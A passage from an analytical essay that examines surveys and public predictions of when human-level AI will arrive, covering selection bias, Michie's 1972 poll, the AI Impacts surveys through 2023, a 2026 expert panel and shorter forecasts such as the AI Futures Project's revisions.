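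The peak more likely comes from giving too much weight to enthusiasts. In Armstrong's 2016 recount, AGI researchers and futurists made 28 of the 58 predictions, and half of theirs were for 10 to 25 years ahead. Only seven of the other 30 (23%) fell in that range, no more than a smooth curve would give. Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty, and more often if we allow for having picked the grouping after seeing the figures. Still, the difference suggests that the peak in the database may reflect how many enthusiasts the collectors found.

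Predictions could seem to stay a constant distance ahead if people recorded only those that fell within a fixed number of years from the time of writing. Suppose people mention AI only if they expect it within thirty years, because most books about the future cover no more than that. If the typical expectation fell from 80 years to 40, the median recorded prediction would fall only from 22 years to 19, and in both periods about half of the recorded predictions would be 15 to 25 years ahead. The record would match the saying almost exactly, even though the expected wait had halved. The real filter must be much weaker, since the median prediction in the edited database is 30 years ahead, but a weaker filter would still hide some of any change.

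Selective recording could also make forecasts appear to have changed when they hadn't. The six predictions from before 1980 may give shorter timelines than later ones only because early sceptics, like Pierce, didn't publish dates. Michie's survey, which had about ten times as many participants as there were early predictions, produced more cautious answers. AI Impacts treats these as "substantial evidence" that researchers then were not much more optimistic than those in modern surveys.

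### Effects on the other two claims

These biases should make the Maes–Garreau law look truer than it is. A 70-year-old who expects AI in fifty years has less personal reason to write about it than a 30-year-old who expects the same. If such older people stay silent, published predictions will get shorter with age even if opinions don't. The database also leans towards people interested in transhumanism, many of whom hope that technology will let them escape death. Yet the correlation between age and predicted time to AI was almost exactly zero. Because the database was biased in the law's favour, this result is stronger evidence against the law than the same result from a representative sample would be.

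The biases can hide a difference between experts and non-experts or create one. If experts typically expected AI in 40 years and everyone else in 80, the thirty-year filter would leave medians of 19 and 22 years, and the two groups would look almost the same. Self-selection can make experts' dates earlier than other people's even if their training has taught them nothing about when AI will arrive.

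## What repeated surveys of researchers show

Repeated surveys test the constant-distance claim better than public statements do, because they depend less on who chooses to publish. Surveys may also give somewhat later dates than public statements, so it is safest to compare them only with one another. But for decades hardly anyone ran them, and AI Impacts knows of only one from before 2005.

### Michie's 67 computer scientists

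In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence gave their views on its future. Michie published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He thought there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so one could only record "samples of subjective opinion", and he gave no date himself.

One question asked how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50, and 42% said more than 50. So only about a quarter of these researchers expected human-level AI within twenty years, whereas the popular saying implies that everyone did at the time.

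Michie printed the answers only as a graph, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that he may not have run the poll himself. Another AI Impacts page gives the number of respondents as 63. Neither 63 nor 67 answers can produce all three percentages, but 60 can (16, 19 and 25 people), so perhaps a few people skipped this question.

The median answer is also uncertain, because respondents don't seem to have had any option between 20 and 50 years. Someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years would have had to pick one or the other. AI Impacts records the median as 50 years, the third longest of the eleven surveys it compared. A lognormal curve drawn through the three shares gives a median of about 40 years, at the upper end of the 20 to 40 years that AI Impacts found common in later surveys. Michie's respondents were therefore either typical or slightly cautious.

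Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the predictions in Michie's 1972 survey had not yet been proved wrong. The 50-year predictions expired in 2022, so only the 42% of respondents who said more than 50 years could still be right.

### Half a century of distances

Later surveys used different milestones. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Walsh used the same milestone in 2017. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts asked about a more demanding one, unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

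The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newest survey with dates. It gives answers from April and May 2026 by a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with those of a group of superforecasters. The survey's milestone covers only non-physical work.

The table shows the median date from each survey. The dates for the 2006 to 2012 surveys come from AI Impacts' collection, and those surveys used various definitions of human-level AI.

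| Year | Who answered | Milestone | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Adult human level | 1992–2022 | 20–50 |
| 2006 | AI researchers and others, AI@50 conference | Human level, various definitions | 2056 | 50 |
| 2009 | AGI researchers, AGI-09 conference | Human level, various definitions | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | AGI researchers and others, Future of Humanity Institute | Human level, various definitions | 2050 | 39 |
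| 2011–12 | AI researchers interviewed by Kruel | Human level, various definitions | 2062 | about 50 |
| 2011–12 | AGI researchers interviewed by Kruel | Human level, various definitions | 2031 | about 20 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four expert groups | Most professions | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | Every task | 2061 | 45 |
| 2017 | 200 AI experts | Most professions | 2061 | 44 |
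| 2017 | 101 robotics experts | Most professions | 2065 | 48 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Every task | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Expert panel | Non-physical work | 2050 | 24 |
| 2026 | Superforecasters | Non-physical work | 2047 | 21 |

Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable, and "various definitions" is too vague to count as one. In the two surveys about most professions, the distance was roughly 27–38 years in 2012 and 44 or more in 2017. This difference probably reflects who answered, because Müller and Bostrom's sample included many AGI researchers, who tend to give earlier dates.

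Up to 2022, most of the distances lie between about 30 and 50 years, with no obvious trend. This is the best survey evidence that the distance stays constant, although it is nearer forty years than twenty. The evidence is limited because there are no surveys between 1972 and 2006, so the distance could have halved and doubled again in those years without being recorded.

### The drop in 2023

The three surveys about every task are the best series available, because Grace and her colleagues asked the same kind of researcher the same question each time. Between 2016 and 2022 the predicted date hardly changed, from 2061 to 2060, so the time remaining fell from 45 years to 38. In 2023 the predicted date moved to 2047, only 24 years away. If the time remaining had stayed at 45 years, the 2023 respondents would have said 2068.

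Grace and colleagues tested the drop on the half of the respondents who had named years for given probabilities, and found that a difference this large would be very unlikely if opinion had not changed (p = .0001). They had invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest. The 2023 survey came after the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety.

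The date by which respondents gave a 10% chance moved by much less than 13 years, from 2029 to 2027. Grace and colleagues also asked in both years about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The expected date for these came forward by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of the tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but it is still odd that forecasts for individual tasks changed so much less than the forecast for AI doing every task.

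As of spring 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated 2047 as the most recent date from a large expert survey. It was the first median from a broad survey of AI researchers to fall 15 to 25 years away, close to the twenty years of the popular saying. The median entered that range because the predicted wait had shrunk, whereas the saying implies that the wait stays the same.

### Tasks or occupations

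Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about tasks, and asked a separate group, chosen at random, when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

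The forecast dates for the two events were 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and even further apart in the earlier surveys, though the events should be nearly the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. One difference is that the people who got the occupations question had first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a hard case may have led them to give later dates for all occupations. Only the people who got the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but it's hard to see how that could account for a gap of 69 years.

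The direction of the trend even depends on the question asked. From 2016 to 2022, the distance fell by seven years when the question was about tasks but grew by 22 years when it was about occupations. Someone who saw only the occupations figures would have concluded in 2022 that human-level AI was receding fast, because its predicted date had moved 28 years later in six years. In 2023, the distance fell sharply in both versions.

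Forecasts also depended on how respondents had to express their uncertainty. Half of them named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the date by which AI had an even chance of being able to do every task was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second. The first figure is close to the twenty years in the saying, and the second is close to Platt's thirty.

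The effect of the method doesn't explain the drop, because both surveys used the same mixture of the two. Even the longer of the two distances in 2023 was shorter than the combined figure for 2022. (Grace and colleagues put that figure at 37 years, while subtracting 2022 from 2060 gives 38. An earlier release of the same results gave the date as 2059.)

How the question is asked matters for comparisons with other surveys. Walsh gave respondents probabilities and asked for years, so his 2017 figure of 44 years for AI experts should be compared with the 2023 figure of 17 years, not 24. That makes the fall much larger, even though the 2023 respondents were judging a harder milestone.

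The figures called medians aren't all the same statistic either. Walsh sorted his respondents' dates and took the middle one. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year at which the average reached 50%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that switching from averages to medians greatly affects the combined forecast, but expresses very low confidence that the switch would be an improvement. It also suggests describing the results as forecasts for "all tasks or occupations" together, which would prevent readers from selectively quoting one date.

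In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it, rather than asking for a date. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. That is close to the answer for tasks but far from the answer for occupations.

### The expert panel of 2026

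The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when a commercially available system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. This is an easier target than machines that do every task better and more cheaply, because it excludes physical work and allows a higher price. People with the same views should therefore give it an earlier date than the 2047 forecast for the harder target, but the panel's experts gave 2050.

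The 2026 panel was thus probably more cautious than the 2023 researchers, or the two methods of asking and averaging differ enough to hide a change. The panellists also weren't all AI researchers. The two rows of 24 years in the table are therefore not proof that the forecast distance to human-level AI has stayed the same since 2023.

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and they gave that an 80% chance. Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. They put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall even-odds date is about halfway between, around 2057, which is 31 years away instead of 24. The panel was also predicting when its members would *agree* that the system exists, which could be some time after it does.

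The same panel provides some rare evidence on whether individuals change their minds, because it questioned the same people twice, whereas the surveys of 2016 and 2022 mostly reached different people. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, and they concern AI's importance rather than when human-level AI will arrive.

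A newer survey asked researchers about policy. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People could hold that view whether they expect human-level AI in three years or thirty.

### Forecasters who expect it within a few years

Other forecasters have given much earlier dates. In a 2025 survey by the website AI Digest, the median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, five years away, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That forecasting group also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as tracking something like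 that scenario's worldview, so it probably attracted people who already took such a surge seriously.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, the group moved its forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, changed his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo's expected wait for that milestone had fallen from about four years to just over two.

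The forecasts had become only slightly shorter by August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised them again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They became much shorter in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

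Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a report that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. From METR's figures, they calculated that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Three months earlier, none of their models had given more than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The methods they tried gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

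Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, also reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individual forecasters, which a repeated survey with new respondents can't do. The forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. Someone who always says "twenty years" would have moved their date later each year.

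### Which milestones are comparable

Part of the difference between 2027 and 2050 comes from what the forecasts are about.

| Forecast | What the AI must do | Physical work | Limit on cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2023 | Beat human workers at every task | Included | Cheaper than humans | 2047 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals at most tasks in each job | Excluded | Five times human cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
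| AI Digest survey, 2025 | Beat humans at every cognitive task | Excluded | None | 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | Not the main test | None | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Replace the best AI researchers | Excluded | None | Likely in 2027 |

The 2027 date in the last row isn't comparable with any of the survey medians, because it concerns a single occupation. The closest match in the surveys is AI researcher, one of the four jobs that Grace and colleagues asked about. Between 2016 and the later surveys, the date for that job moved earlier, while the dates for the other three moved later.

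The forecast for AI that beats top experts is a better match for the expert panel's milestone, since Lifland and colleagues describe such AI as able to automate all white-collar work. It would need to be more capable than the panel's milestone requires. The panel's definition adds conditions about price, sale to the public and general agreement, which might take a few years to satisfy. But the panel gave its milestone only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that it happens this century. The different definitions can't account for most of a gap of more than twenty years, so the two groups must disagree about AI.

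Some of the disagreement may be due to timing, since the panel answered in April and May, before the METR report that changed the other group's minds. But timing can't explain all of it, because the AI Digest forecasters had already named 2030 in 2025, before the report existed. Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s, between the two groups' forecasts.

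### A split with a long history

The disagreement is older than the current forecasts. In Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012, the medians for AGI researchers and other AI researchers were 31 years apart. The present gap between the expert panel and Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to beat top experts by about 2028, is smaller, at roughly 22 years. But it is much larger relative to how long each group expects to wait. The panel expects to wait about twenty times as long as Lifland and colleagues, while one of Kruel's groups expected to wait two and a half times as long as the other.

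In most surveys of AI researchers in general up to 2017, the predicted wait for human-level AI was around forty or fifty years. It shrank slowly until 2022, then dropped to 24 years in 2023. It is unclear whether it has kept shrinking since then, because the 2026 panel answered a different question.

The groups that expected AI soonest have, by contrast, given dates close to 2030 since 2011, while the predicted wait has fallen from about 20 years to little more than one. The AGI researchers at the 2009 conference said 2040, those Kruel surveyed said 2031, the AI Digest forecasters said 2030, and the forecasts of November 2026 centre on about 2028. These are different people predicting somewhat different things, and picking the most optimistic group each time will tend to produce early dates.
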